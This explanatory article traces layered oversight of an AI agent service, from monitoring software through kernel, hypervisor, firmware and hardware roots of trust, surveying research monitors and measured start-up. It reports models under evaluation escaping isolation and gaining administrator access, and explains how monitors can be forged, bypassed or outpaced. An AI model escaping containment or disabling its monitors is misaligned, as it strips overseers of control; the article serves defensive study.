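# Who monitors the monitor of an AI service: layered oversight down to the hardware

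## The layers beneath an AI service and the question of a root

In computer security, a monitor is a component that observes another component and reports or stops behaviour that breaks a rule. Companies that run AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file system, a web browser or a command line) use monitors to catch harmful actions before they take effect, or soon after. But a monitor is also a program, so it can crash, an attacker can alter it, and an agent with enough access to the machine could switch it off. Engineers therefore put a second monitor beneath the first, in a part of the machine that the first cannot access, and sometimes a third beneath the second. This leaves open where the chain ends and what the last monitor depends on.

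The example used throughout is an AI agent that runs on a server, where it reads files, fetches web pages and executes commands. A monitoring service runs beside it, reads each of the agent's tool calls and blocks those that break the operator's rules. A component in the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks that the monitoring service is running and that nobody has altered it. A security feature of the hardware checks the kernel. No component above the hardware supplies the evidence for its own soundness.

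The arrangement matters to operators in 2026 because agents have already escaped containment. In July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents went on to gain administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines, the kind of infrastructure that a monitor on those machines would depend on.

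### Layers and privilege

From top to bottom, the server looks roughly like this:

- Applications. The agent and the monitoring service are both ordinary programs, and they obtain memory, files and network connections through requests to the kernel.
- The kernel, which controls memory, devices and all ordinary programs.
- The hypervisor, software beneath the kernel that runs whole operating systems as virtual machines. On a rented cloud server it usually belongs to the cloud provider, while the customer controls the kernel above it.
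- Firmware, the low-level software in or beside a chip that starts the machine and runs its parts.
- The security processor, a small separate processor that holds keys and runs firmware of its own.
- Silicon, the circuits that execute everything above.

The layers are harder to put in order near the bottom. "Firmware" covers many programs. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists among them start-up firmware and the firmware of the board's management controller and of accelerator cards. Some of these programs run beside the main processor, not under it.

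A layer is "lower" than another when it has more privilege. The processor has several modes, and software must run in a privileged one to change the tables that map a program's memory addresses to physical memory. The kernel writes those tables for applications, so it can read and overwrite the monitoring service's memory, while the service cannot access the kernel's. The hypervisor uses another set of tables to confine the kernel in the same way. The start-up firmware runs before both of them and loads the software that follows.

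A lower layer can read and change a higher one, but not the reverse. This rule assumes the machine has no faults, and a fault in the kernel may let a program above it take control. Some processors also deliberately limit a lower layer's access by providing a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, in some designs even from the hypervisor.

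This asymmetry limits what a monitor can detect in the layers below it. Bartock and colleagues cite LoJax, malicious firmware discovered in August 2018. It survived reinstallation of the operating system, and standard virus scans run from the kernel could not detect it. Even scanners that worked correctly missed it, because they ran in a layer above the firmware.

### Why a monitor's report on itself is no evidence

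Self-monitoring is an arrangement in which the evidence that a component is sound comes from that component, or from something it can alter. Suppose the monitoring service sends the operator a message every minute: "healthy". How much should the operator learn from it? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{compromised}\mid\text{"healthy"})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{"healthy"})}=\frac{P(\text{"healthy"}\mid\text{compromised})}{P(\text{"healthy"}\mid\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(\text{compromised})}{P(\text{sound})}$$

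A sound service sends the message almost every time, so the lower term of the middle fraction is close to 1. An attacker who controls the service can send the same message on the same schedule, which makes the upper term equal to the lower one. The fraction is then 1 and the odds do not change. An operator who began with a 2 per cent suspicion still has it after ten thousand healthy reports.

The message is still worth sending. Services crash far more often than attackers capture them, and a crashed service stops sending it, so a missing message is informative. The argument applies only where somebody controls the service and has a reason to hide that control.

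A digital signature on the message doesn't help if the service holds the signing key, because whoever controls the service can use the key. A separate health checker that the service has permission to stop or edit doesn't help either, nor does a log file that the service can rewrite.

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that much of the software that guards AI agents today has this weakness in an even plainer form. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used interface through which agents call tools. Safety checks on those calls often come as a library that the agent's own process loads. The library shares the agent's memory and privilege, so code in that process can undo any defence the library puts up. Better code in the library would not change this, because no privilege boundary separates the library from the agent. Son moves the check into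 the kernel of an experimental operating system, Anima OS, where the agent's code cannot address the checker's memory. That goes further than the running example, in which the monitoring service remains an ordinary program and the kernel only watches over it.

### The reference monitor

Son describes the gateway as a reference monitor, an idea that entered computer security through a study for the US Air Force. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported a panel's work on a new problem, which was that people with different security clearances needed to share one computer and one of them might be hostile. Guards and locked doors don't stop someone with a legitimate account who can write and run programs. Anderson concluded that the defence has to be in whatever controls the execution of programs.

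The reference monitor checks every attempt by any program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of permitted uses. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, the things they might want to use along the top, and in each cell the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

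1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some group of programs is exempt, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they must then be tamper-proof and small enough to verify themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

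The last requirement is stricter than it may look. Anderson had little faith in "tiger teams", groups of testers who try to break into a system. Any hole they find is real, but if they find none, the operator still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

A commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, shows how the requirements work together. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But to read or write a device, the program called on the supervisor, the privileged core of GCOS III, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself is counted as the mechanism, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. To show that the mechanism was not protected against tampering,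 Anderson pointed to the testers who had already broken in.

Failures of the second requirement are easy to overlook because they don't require an attack. Before the July incident, OpenAI already ran monitors on its models' chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem) during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during the evaluations in which the incident took place. OpenAI estimates in retrospect that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

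Son's gateway does well on the first requirement, as long as the kernel is not compromised, and less well on the other two. Son counted 59 paths from agents and programs to the rest of the system and found six system calls, open to ordinary programs, that reach resources without passing the gate. Their repair was left to a later version. The kernel that contains the gate has about 194,000 lines of code. The GCOS III figure counts instructions, and one line usually compiles to several, so comparing the two numbers directly, if anything, understates the newer system's relative size. The whole kernel counts because a fault anywhere in it could expose the gate, and Son places kernel faults outside the scope of the design.

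Anderson's reference monitor also assumes that the system knows who its users are, that the building and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works. Anderson was not very concerned about hardware, because experience with large shared machines suggested that its failures had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents. That judgement was about breakdowns, and Anderson still assumed that the layer below the monitor was sound.

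### The trusted computing base and the root of trust

A system's trusted computing base consists of all the parts whose failure could break the system's security. "Trusted" means that the operator depends on the part, whether or not it is trustworthy. For the rule "no forbidden tool call takes effect", the example server's trusted computing base contains the monitoring service, the kernel, the hypervisor, the firmware, the security processor and the silicon. The agent is outside it because the rule is supposed to hold however the agent behaves.

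The monitoring service remains part of the trusted base even with the kernel check, because an unaltered service can still let a forbidden call through by mistake. The check makes some failures of the service visible, but it also adds code to the kernel, which everything above already depended on. NIST's project page *Roots of Trust* points out that a weakness in any component beneath a software security mechanism could undermine that mechanism.

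At the bottom of the base is a root of trust, a component that the rest of the system assumes is sound without another component checking it. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* gives two definitions. One is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted", and the other is highly reliable hardware, firmware and software that performs specific, critical security functions. The first describes a place in an argument, while the second describes a quality one would want a component in that place to have. A reader who conflates them may think that someone has established the component's reliability.

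AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian glossary of information security, gives a blunter definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 11889: a root of trust must work as intended at all times, "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". On this definition, the component has to be reliable because nothing checks it. The designer must make it reliable, since its position in the system does not.

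Arbaugh and Farber's *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* uses the same structure to reason about how a computer starts. The hardware is layer 0, and the layers above it are numbered upwards. If layer *i* is intact and checks layer *i* + 1 before handing over control, then layer *i* + 1 is intact when it starts. Repeating this step extends integrity up to the applications. This is a proof by induction, but the repeated step cannot establish the first case, that layer 0 is intact. The paper explicitly presumes that the hardware is valid.

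### Protecting, measuring and judging

"Monitoring" is a loose word, and in the example it runs together three jobs that call for different mechanisms.

Protecting a component means preventing others from altering or stopping it. The kernel protects the monitoring service by keeping the agent out of the service's memory. Bartock and colleagues describe a hardware protection called the shadow stack, a second copy of the addresses that a program's functions return to. The processor compares the copies at each return and raises an exception if they differ, which blocks a common way of hijacking a running program.

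Measuring a component means recording a hash of its code, or inspecting its state, and comparing the result with a known good value. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and any change to the file yields a different number. In the example, the kernel component measures the monitoring service. A measurement reveals an alteration after the fact but does not prevent it, and only someone who has the correct value can detect the alteration this way.

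In the example, only the monitoring service judges the agent, meaning that it decides whether the agent's behaviour breaks a rule. If the service mistakes the deletion of a company's backups for routine maintenance, the backups are lost even though the service's memory is safe from the agent and its hash matches. Before the kernel component could judge the tool calls too, it would have to bridge the semantic gap, the difference between the raw data it reads and the meaning it needs.

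Son's experiments show that a well-protected monitor can still be a poor judge of requests. On 101 test requests, 37 of them dangerous, the full gateway scored 0.789 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching dangerous requests and penalises false alarms. When Son removed the step in which a language model classifies each request and left only the hand-written rules, the score fell to 0.357, although the gate still sat in the kernel, as well protected as before. The rules and the audit log together took about 11 millionths of a second per call, while the language model's verdict took about a third of a second with two of the three models timed and over half a second with the other. The benchmark is small and Son tested Son's own system, so the scores are limited evidence of how such a gate would perform in service, but the size of the drop is hard to explain away.

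### Chains of trust and chains of monitors

A chain of trust is a series of start-up stages in which, as Bartock and colleagues define it, each software module must measure the next before handing over control. A chain of monitors is a series of components in which each running component is observed by one closer to the hardware. The two are easy to confuse because both connect the application to the hardware and may use hashes, but a chain of trust produces evidence during start-up, while a chain of monitors produces it as the components run.

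Suppose the example server starts on Monday and every stage matches its known good value. On Thursday, an attacker alters the monitoring service in memory. Monday's record is still an accurate account of what the machine loaded that day, so only a check made on Thursday can find the alteration. The kernel component performs such a check, but its result is reliable only if the kernel component is itself intact on Thursday. Monday's record shows that the machine started with the right kernel, but not that the kernel stayed unaltered over the next three days. For that, the operator relies on the hardware feature that checks the kernel.

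That feature consists of circuits and, in many designs, its own firmware, and nothing in the example checks them while they run. If the feature reports that it is sound, it is monitoring itself, and the operator's odds do not change. The operator could put another component beneath it, send the evidence to a different machine, have several components check one another, or stop there and assume that the hardware is sound. Where does a chain of monitors end, and does the operator have better reason to trust whatever is at the end than to trust the monitoring service at the start?

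## The case for watching each layer from below

The operator in the running example relies on a component in the kernel to check the monitoring service. An attacker who controls the kernel also controls that component and can make it report that nothing is wrong. Security researchers faced the same problem two decades ago with rootkits, sets of programs that an intruder with administrator rights installs to stay hidden. A simple rootkit replaces the utilities that list running programs, files and network connections, and an administrator can expose it by running clean copies of those utilities from read-only media. If the rootkit has altered the kernel, the clean copies don't help, because they also get their lists from the kernel.

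In *Copilot* (2004), Petroni, Fraser and colleagues surveyed nine programs that administrators then used to find kernel rootkits. All nine depended on the kernel in some way. Some looked for symptoms visible to an ordinary program, such as a directory whose count of subdirectories didn't match its contents. Others read the kernel's memory through an interface that the kernel provides, so an altered kernel could supply false contents. The most capable, St. Michael, ran as a module inside the kernel, where it could restore altered code from a backup and sometimes block a change as it happened, but a rootkit already in the kernel could modify or replace that module. Each new detector prompted rootkit authors to alter more of the kernel, and Petroni and colleagues thought the rootkit authors had the advantage.

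They proposed a monitor that does not rely on the kernel. It should have its own processor, a way to read the kernel's memory without the kernel's help, and a reporting link that the kernel cannot cut.

### Copilot, a second computer inside the first

Copilot is a small computer on an add-in card that plugs into the PCI bus, a shared connection between devices such as network cards and the rest of the machine. Devices on this bus can use direct memory access to read and write main memory without involving the processor. Copilot uses this access to read the kernel's memory and sends its reports over a separate cable to an administrator's laptop.

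The card first has to find the kernel. Software refers to memory by virtual addresses, while the card needs physical ones. The 32-bit Linux kernels of the time kept much of their memory at a fixed offset, so for that region

$$\text{physical address} = \text{virtual address} - \mathtt{0xC0000000}$$

That region also contains the kernel's page tables, which map all other virtual addresses to physical ones. Copilot finds the tables by subtraction and uses them to translate the other addresses. Linux never swaps kernel memory to disk, so the code Copilot needs to check is always in memory.

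Copilot then hashes the kernel's code, the code of any loaded modules, and the system call table, which lists the addresses of the kernel functions that handle requests from programs. It compares the hashes with known good values, computed when the administrator believes the kernel is sound. Copilot checks the table because an attacker may load new code into unused memory, and the processors of the time did not mark which memory held code and which held data. Petroni and colleagues reasoned that foreign code is harmless unless something causes the kernel to run it, so they checked the places where an attacker could redirect the kernel to it. Because Copilot looks for any change rather than signs of known rootkits, it can also detect new ones.

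Because the card reports over a separate cable, the monitored machine needs no extra software, and an attacker in its kernel cannot suppress the reports. The laptop also polls the card, so the administrator notices if the card stops working. Copilot is not fully independent, because it draws power from the monitored machine and an attacker there could disable it by resetting the bus. On most systems that means restarting the machine or resetting every device on the bus, possibly including the network card that carries the attacker's connection.

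Petroni and colleagues tested Copilot on 12 publicly available rootkits, and it detected each within 30 seconds, the interval between its checks. Six were complete enough for a real intruder to use, while the others each demonstrated a single technique, such as hiding a program or logging keystrokes. Ten of the twelve altered the system call table, the only table of its kind that the prototype checked. The result is therefore good evidence that Copilot detects the most common rootkit design of the time, but weaker evidence that it detects rootkits that redirect the kernel by other means.

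Petroni and colleagues measured the slowdown by running the machine as a web server with 90 simulated clients. Checks every 30 seconds reduced throughput by 0.84 per cent, every 15 seconds by 1.59 per cent and every 5 seconds by 3.8 per cent. Continuous checking reduced it by 13.5 per cent, probably because the card and the processor compete for access to memory. The researchers considered 30 seconds a very conservative interval, since intruders typically come back days or weeks after breaking in. An AI agent that issues several commands a minute could do damage well within that interval.

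A "no change" report from Copilot is stronger evidence than the monitoring service's own "healthy" message, because an attacker who controls the kernel can forge the message but not the card's report. Suppose four out of five rootkits would alter something the card checks. A "no change" report then multiplies the odds of compromise by about 0.2, which lowers a suspicion of 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The next such report adds very little, because a rootkit that didn't alter the checked regions before the first check usually won't alter them before the second.

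Petroni and colleagues acknowledged several limits of the card. It cannot pause the processor or read its registers, the small stores that hold the processor's working state, so it can never guarantee that no foreign code has run. It misses any change that an intruder makes and reverses between two checks. It also cannot detect code that stays in the processor's cache, a small fast memory separate from main memory. The kernel's list of running programs changes so quickly that the card may read it halfway through an update. The prototype does not check this list, although some rootkits alter it. If the kernel was already compromised when Copilot recorded its known good values, Copilot compares later readings against the compromised state.

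An administrator also has to judge Copilot's reports. Loading a driver, the software that operates a device, legitimately changes the kernel, and some of these changes produce the same kind of report as a rootkit. The administrator therefore has to know whether somebody has just loaded a driver. Petroni and colleagues suggested that a program with a list of acceptable modules might make some of these decisions, but they had not built one.

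### Monitoring from a hypervisor

Unlike the card, a hypervisor can interrupt the kernel at a privileged operation, inspect the processor's state, and allow or block the operation, because it controls the virtual machine's access to memory and devices. A monitor that uses a hypervisor can therefore prevent an attack as well as detect one.

*Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017), a doctoral thesis at KTH, describes a monitor that runs beside Linux on a small hypervisor and stops attackers from injecting their own code into Linux. The monitor has a complete view of Linux, but the hypervisor keeps Linux out of the monitor's memory. Nemati considered Linux's own security modules insufficient where the stakes are high, because an attacker who compromises the kernel can compromise them too.

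This only helps if the hypervisor is itself sound, and Nemati tried to prove that it was. The hypervisor is small enough for the complete analysis that Anderson had demanded of a reference monitor. Nemati proved that a model of it keeps the software components isolated from one another, then extended the proof to the machine code, partly by automated methods. But the proof assumed a machine without caches, and the same thesis describes how an attacker could breach the isolation by measuring cache effects. Nemati offers countermeasures and a way to repair the proof. The work is limited to single-core processors.

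Commercial hypervisors are much harder to prove correct. In *HyperCheck* (2013), Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted 73 vulnerabilities for the Xen hypervisor and 30 for VMware ESX in the US National Vulnerability Database. They treated the hypervisor as another layer that needed a monitor beneath it.

### Sprobes and the secure world of a phone

Ge, Vijayakumar and Jaeger (2014), in *SPROBES*, judged that virtualisation on phones was either unavailable or too resource-intensive. A separate co-processor like Copilot's could not read the main processor's registers. They instead used TrustZone, a feature of ARM processors that divides the machine into a "normal world", where the operating system runs, and a "secure world" for sensitive code. Code in the secure world can read and write the normal world's memory, but code in the normal world cannot access the secure world's.

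TrustZone gives the monitor a protected place to run, the secure world, but unlike a hypervisor, it gives the monitor no control over how the normal kernel manages its memory. The secure world and the kernel's normal world take turns on the processor, and a kernel under an attacker's control could keep running without switching to the secure world when a check is needed. Ge and colleagues therefore let the secure world replace selected kernel instructions with one that switches worlds. They call each replacement an Sprobe. When the kernel reaches an Sprobe, the processor enters the secure world, where a handler receives the true register contents, performs its check, and returns control to the kernel.

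An intruder in the kernel would naturally want to remove the probes. Ge and colleagues found that 12 of them, placed in version 2.6.38 of the Linux kernel, were enough to enforce five conditions:

- The kernel never runs code from the memory of ordinary programs.
- No page of memory is writable and executable at the same time.
- The processor always uses a legitimate page table.
- The secure world checks every change to a page table.
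- The memory management unit, the circuit that enforces all of these permissions, stays on.

Under these conditions the kernel's code stays read-only. The probes are part of that code, so they also protect one another. The conditions must hold at the outset, so Ge and colleagues assume the kernel is free of rootkits until the first ordinary program starts. They also trust all the code in the secure world, the check of the kernel image at start-up, and the hardware that keeps other devices from writing to protected memory. Their design doesn't support loading new modules into the running kernel, which they considered unnecessary on a phone because its maker knows all the hardware in advance.

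The guarantee stops an intruder from adding code to the kernel, but not from running the approved code in a harmful order. Ge and colleagues used an emulator that counts instructions but doesn't model time, so there is little evidence of how much a real phone would slow down. Each probe the kernel reached added 5,611 instructions. Most probes never fired in normal use, and the rest either accounted for less than 2 per cent of all instructions or did checks that a hypervisor-based monitor would also need.

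### HyperCheck and system management mode

Intel and AMD server processors have a mode that is more privileged than the hypervisor, called system management mode. It runs firmware code while the operating system is paused, for jobs such as power management. During start-up, the firmware loads this code into a reserved part of memory and locks it, so neither the kernel nor the hypervisor can change the code before the next restart. When the processor enters the mode, it saves its registers in the same reserved memory.

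HyperCheck uses these properties to observe everything above the firmware. At intervals the processor enters system management mode, where HyperCheck checks two registers and sends a snapshot of the hypervisor's and operating system's code and control tables to a second machine through an ordinary network card. The second machine compares each snapshot with the previous one and alerts an administrator if they differ. As with Copilot, a person then decides whether the change was a normal update or an intrusion.

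Zhang and colleagues thought a PCI card insufficient mainly because it cannot read the processor's registers. Certain registers determine which region of memory the processor uses for a given table. If an attacker makes the processor use an altered copy elsewhere, the card keeps checking the intact original, which the processor no longer uses. HyperCheck can detect this switch because it reads the registers. It needs no special hardware except a dedicated network card.

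Zhang and colleagues built two prototypes. The first modified the closed firmware of a Dell desktop. It needed the machine's reserved memory to be unlocked and a kernel module to prepare the network packets, so it still relied in part on the layer it was checking. The second used Coreboot, an open-source firmware, and removed both weaknesses. In tests, both prototypes detected all eleven of the team's alterations to Xen, its privileged control system, Linux and Windows.

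A full round of checking, which transmitted about 2.8 megabytes of code, took less than 90 million processor cycles, or 90 milliseconds on a 1 GHz processor. All other software on the processor waits during that time. On the later prototype, a check every 5 seconds slowed the machine by 2 per cent and a check every second slowed it by 11 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing at random, so that an intruder could not predict the next check and remove traces of the intrusion beforehand.

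The design trusts the firmware and the second machine. HyperCheck added only about 200 lines of code to Coreboot, but Coreboot's source had about 232,000 lines, more than the kernel that protects Son's gateway. A single machine needs only part of that source, so the comparison somewhat overstates the difference, but a lower layer still isn't necessarily small. Zhang and colleagues knew of no general way to bypass a locked system management mode. They reported that researchers had once bypassed the lock through a flaw in processor design, which Intel and firmware vendors then fixed, and that others had bypassed the protection on firmware updates.

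HyperCheck doesn't check data that changes in normal operation. Like Copilot, it needs contents that stay still long enough to compare.

### Snapshots and events

Periodic checks can miss short-lived changes wherever the monitor runs. If a change lasts for a time *d* and snapshots come at a longer interval *T*, the chance that one catches the change is *d*/*T*, provided the two timings are unrelated. A monitor that checks every 30 seconds would catch a three-second change about one time in ten. Copilot detected every rootkit in its test, but those rootkits stayed in place.

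Lee, Moon and colleagues (2013) measured the effect in *KI-Mon*. They ran 100 attacks, each of which briefly altered the kernel's list of loaded modules and then restored it. A monitor that took 1,000 snapshots a second caught 4 per cent of the attacks. At its highest frequency, above 10,000 a second, it caught 70 per cent. Their own monitor, KI-Mon, caught all 100. By the formula, the 4 per cent rate implies that each change lasted about 40 millionths of a second. Catching 70 per cent would then require about 17,500 snapshots a second, which is consistent with the reported frequency of above 10,000.

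KI-Mon responds to memory writes. Its hardware sits on the connection between the monitored processor and memory, where it observes every write. It ignores writes outside the regions it monitors and writes whose value is on a list of harmless ones. The rest go to KI-Mon's own processor, which is idle until a write arrives and then runs a check suited to the data. The snapshot monitor, by contrast, works constantly. When Lee and colleagues ran it more than once a millisecond, the monitored machine lost over a fifth of its memory bandwidth.

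Event-driven monitoring can also check data that changes legitimately, such as the list of loaded modules. When a module disappears from the list, a rootkit may have hidden it, or the kernel may have unloaded it. When a new module appears, KI-Mon records a hash of its code, waits 30 milliseconds, and looks for the module in the list. If the module is missing, KI-Mon checks whether the same code is still in memory. The kernel frees that memory when it unloads a module normally, so code that remains there without an entry in the list points to a rootkit.

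Lee and colleagues placed the monitor in separate hardware because hypervisors are software and have vulnerabilities of their own. In the prototype, the monitored processor ran at only 50 MHz, and the monitoring hardware could follow only eight regions at once and dropped events when its queue was full. The monitor also has to sit where every write is visible. On many processors, a write can stay in a cache for some time before it reaches the bus, so a monitor attached further out would miss some writes. Someone who knows what the data means must also write a rule for each kind of data. The 100 per cent score applies to one type of attack, repeated 100 times.

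### A co-processor that checks the firmware

HyperCheck depends on system management mode being secure, so something else must check that mode. Signature checks at start-up don't stop an attacker from exploiting a fault in the firmware later. Control of this mode would be valuable to an attacker because only it may rewrite the firmware stored on the machine, and the operating system cannot see what happens there. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues, most of them at HP Labs, therefore moved the monitor to a separate processor in *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (2017). Copilot could not have done this job because it cannot read the mode's memory, and a monitor that runs inside the mode, as HyperCheck does, would be checking itself.

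Their co-processor has its own memory, which the main processor cannot access. In place of snapshots, it receives messages about what the firmware is doing. A modified compiler inserts instructions into the firmware that send a message at three kinds of point:

1. When a function starts and when it ends, the firmware sends the address to which the function will return. The co-processor keeps a shadow stack of these addresses and detects a mismatch.
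2. Before a call whose destination is decided only at run time, the firmware sends the destination. The co-processor checks that it is a function of the type that the source code expects there.
3. At the end of each run, the firmware sends the saved values of two registers that should never change after start-up.

The firmware sends the messages used to monitor it, so Chevalier and colleagues rely on the order of events to keep those messages trustworthy. The messages travel through a queue that the firmware can add to but not edit, and the hardware accepts them only while the processor is in system management mode. To send false messages, an attacker must first divert the firmware from its normal path, and the attempt triggers a message that exposes the diversion before the attacker can send false ones. Chevalier and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the firmware's code while it runs,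 and that no fault allows forged messages without such a diversion. They accept that an attacker could in theory get past the monitor if the second assumption failed.

A specially designed queue was necessary because the links in existing security processors are too slow. A message over such a link takes about 3.75 microseconds at 2 GHz. The firmware function that stores a setting sends 392 packets per run, so sending them over such a link would take nearly 1.5 milliseconds. Intel's guideline allows firmware to hold up the operating system for only 150 microseconds.

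In the simulation, each packet took 128 nanoseconds to send, and the same function ran in about 52 microseconds in total. The co-processor needed around 230 microseconds to process the messages, so it would detect an intrusion within a millisecond, but only after it had happened. Chevalier and colleagues considered that soon enough because they assumed the attacker ultimately wants to survive a restart, and the machine could be restored before then.

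The monitor detected all four attacks in the security test and raised no false alarms. Real vendor firmware is not public, so Chevalier and colleagues wrote their own firmware functions with faults similar to four published ones. Nobody had built the hardware; they tested detection on an emulator and estimated speed on a separate simulator, whose predictions an earlier study had found to be off by 20 per cent on average. The check on call destinations is approximate, because an attacker could still divert a call to the wrong function of the right type. In one of the two firmware packages they examined, 158 of 228 groups of permitted destinations contained a single function, which leaves an attacker no alternative, but the largest group contained 13.

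The monitor has about 1,300 lines of code, far fewer than anything it protects. Nothing in the design checks the co-processor while it runs.

| Monitor | What it checks | What it trusts | Why earlier monitors seemed insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, by Petroni and colleagues | Kernel code, loaded modules and the system call table | The card, the laptop, and a sound kernel when it takes the known good values | They depended on the kernel that they were checking |
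| Monitor beside Linux, by Nemati | Attempts to inject code into Linux | A small hypervisor and the processor | Linux's own protections fall with the kernel |
| Sprobes, by Ge and colleagues | Changes to the kernel's memory settings and page tables | Secure-world code, the start-up check, and a sound kernel until the first program runs | Hypervisors did not suit phones, and co-processors cannot read registers |
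| HyperCheck, by Zhang and colleagues | Code and control tables of hypervisors and kernels, and two registers | The firmware and a second machine | Hypervisors have faults, and PCI cards cannot read registers |
| KI-Mon, by Lee and colleagues | Writes to selected kernel data | Its own hardware and a position where all writes are visible | Snapshots miss brief changes, and hypervisors have faults |
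| Co-processor, by Chevalier and colleagues | The path that firmware takes in system management mode | The co-processor, its queue, and sound firmware at start-up | Start-up checks miss later attacks, and a monitor inside the mode cannot check it independently |

### Kernel protection in products

Some ordinary computers and phones now protect the kernel from outside it. *Neverland* (Yitbarek and Austin, 2019) describes the change in Windows. The 64-bit versions include PatchGuard, which periodically scans the kernel's code, the processor's control registers and the data structures that rootkits commonly alter. PatchGuard runs inside the kernel, and attackers have bypassed it by exploiting kernel flaws. Windows 10 enforces kernel integrity and checks drivers in a separate virtual machine, which the hypervisor isolates from the main operating system. Android phone makers commonly use TrustZone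 for the same purpose.

The move did not end the attacks in either case. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on several generations of the TrustZone-based protections, and in 2018 alone they disclosed multiple serious vulnerabilities in Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. The move did improve security, because an attacker now has to defeat the kernel and then a second, isolated layer, but that second layer is also software with faults.

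Yitbarek and Austin concluded that some of the monitoring software should be removed. In their proposal, once the kernel has started, the hardware locks the kernel's code, its most sensitive settings and certain registers until the next restart. The processor also won't run privileged code from anywhere else. A monitor then doesn't have to check the locked memory for changes. They tested this on an emulated processor with a slightly modified Linux, and the only delay was some tens of milliseconds at start-up. But locking works only for what should stay constant. The list of running programs has to keep changing, so detecting a rootkit that hides a program by editing that list would still require something like KI-Mon.

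Fewer products monitored the layers below the operating system. In 2017, Chevalier and colleagues knew of only one commercial technology that monitored the integrity of system management mode, their own company's HP Sure Start. It uses the processor and chipset to monitor and additional hardware to respond according to a set policy. HP had not published its implementation details, so outsiders could not compare it with the research designs.

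Separate security processors were already common when Chevalier and colleagues designed their co-processor, which they modelled on AMD's Secure Processor and Apple's Secure Enclave. Both have memory that the main processor cannot directly access, and both carry out sensitive tasks, such as handling cryptographic keys, when the main processor requests them. This protects the keys from a compromised kernel, but answering the kernel's requests does not involve checking the kernel itself.

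## The view that the chain ends in a hardware root of trust

Nothing checks the co-processor that Chevalier and colleagues placed beside the firmware, and another monitor beneath it would also go unchecked. One response is to stop adding monitors and trust a component for reasons other than observing it while it runs. In most research on attestation, that component is hardware.

*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) argues for this view from the position of the appraiser, the party that judges attestation evidence. The appraiser can believe the evidence only if the software that produced it was sound. Evidence about that software comes from other software, which must also be sound, so runtime evidence alone "never grounds our trust in anything solid". A hostile operating system with full control of the processor could send the appraiser exactly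 what a sound one would send. The attestation would therefore not change the appraiser's estimate of the odds that the system is sound, just as the "healthy" message from a captured monitoring service would not.

The view dates back to at least 2010, when *Bootstrapping Trust in Commodity Computers* (Parno, McCune and Perrig) surveyed a wide range of secure hardware that could serve as a foundation for trust. One of the five principles in *Attestation*, a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, is that the attestation mechanism must itself be trustworthy.

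One reason to assume that a hardware component is sound, even if nobody checks it, is that its code is fixed or changes only through a controlled update, so an attacker who takes over the operating system cannot rewrite it. The component is also isolated, with its own storage and only a few simple commands, so the software it reports on cannot edit its records. It may also hold a private key that never leaves the hardware in usable form, so no other program can sign in its name. An engineer could in principle confirm all of this by examining how the component was built before the server goes into service, though whether outsiders can audit hardware in practice is a separate dispute.

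These reasons apply to an attacker who can reach only the machine's software. On an ordinary server, the first reason is also weaker than it sounds, because attackers can rewrite the start-up firmware, as they did with LoJax. Thomas and colleagues assume that nobody has changed the firmware, either in the supply chain or afterwards.

### Measured start-up

The usual hardware for this purpose is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small hardware function that stores keys and keeps a tamper-evident record of measurements. It was originally a separate chip, but manufacturers increasingly build it into the main processor. Its record sits in a set of registers, typically 24 of them. Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only submit a new measurement, which the TPM combines with what is already there:

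$$\text{new value}=\text{hash}(\text{old value}\,\|\,\text{new measurement})$$

The symbol ‖ means the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The registers that record start-up return to their initial value only when the machine loses power.

Suppose the example server starts in three stages. The firmware measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the monitoring service, in each case before the next program runs. Call the three measurements $m_B$, $m_K$ and $m_S$, and the register's initial value $r_0$. A sound start-up produces

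$$r_1=\text{hash}(r_0\,\|\,m_B),\qquad r_2=\text{hash}(r_1\,\|\,m_K),\qquad r_3=\text{hash}(r_2\,\|\,m_S)$$

Now suppose an attacker has replaced the kernel on disk with an altered one, whose measurement is $m_K'$. The boot loader is still sound, and it submits $m_K'$ before the altered kernel has executed a single instruction. The register now holds $r_2'=\text{hash}(r_1\,\|\,m_K')$. When the altered kernel takes over, the attacker controls every further command to the TPM, but none of those commands helps:

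- The attacker cannot put $r_2$ back, because the TPM has no command that sets one of these registers to a chosen value.
- Submitting the good kernel's measurement late produces $\text{hash}(r_2'\,\|\,m_K)$, which is a different number from $r_2$.
- To reach the expected final value, the attacker would need some $x$ for which $\text{hash}(r_2'\,\|\,x)=r_3$. With a sound 256-bit hash function, each guess succeeds with a probability of about 1 in $2^{256}$.
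- Cutting the power clears the register, but the firmware and the boot loader then run first again, and the boot loader submits $m_K'$ again.

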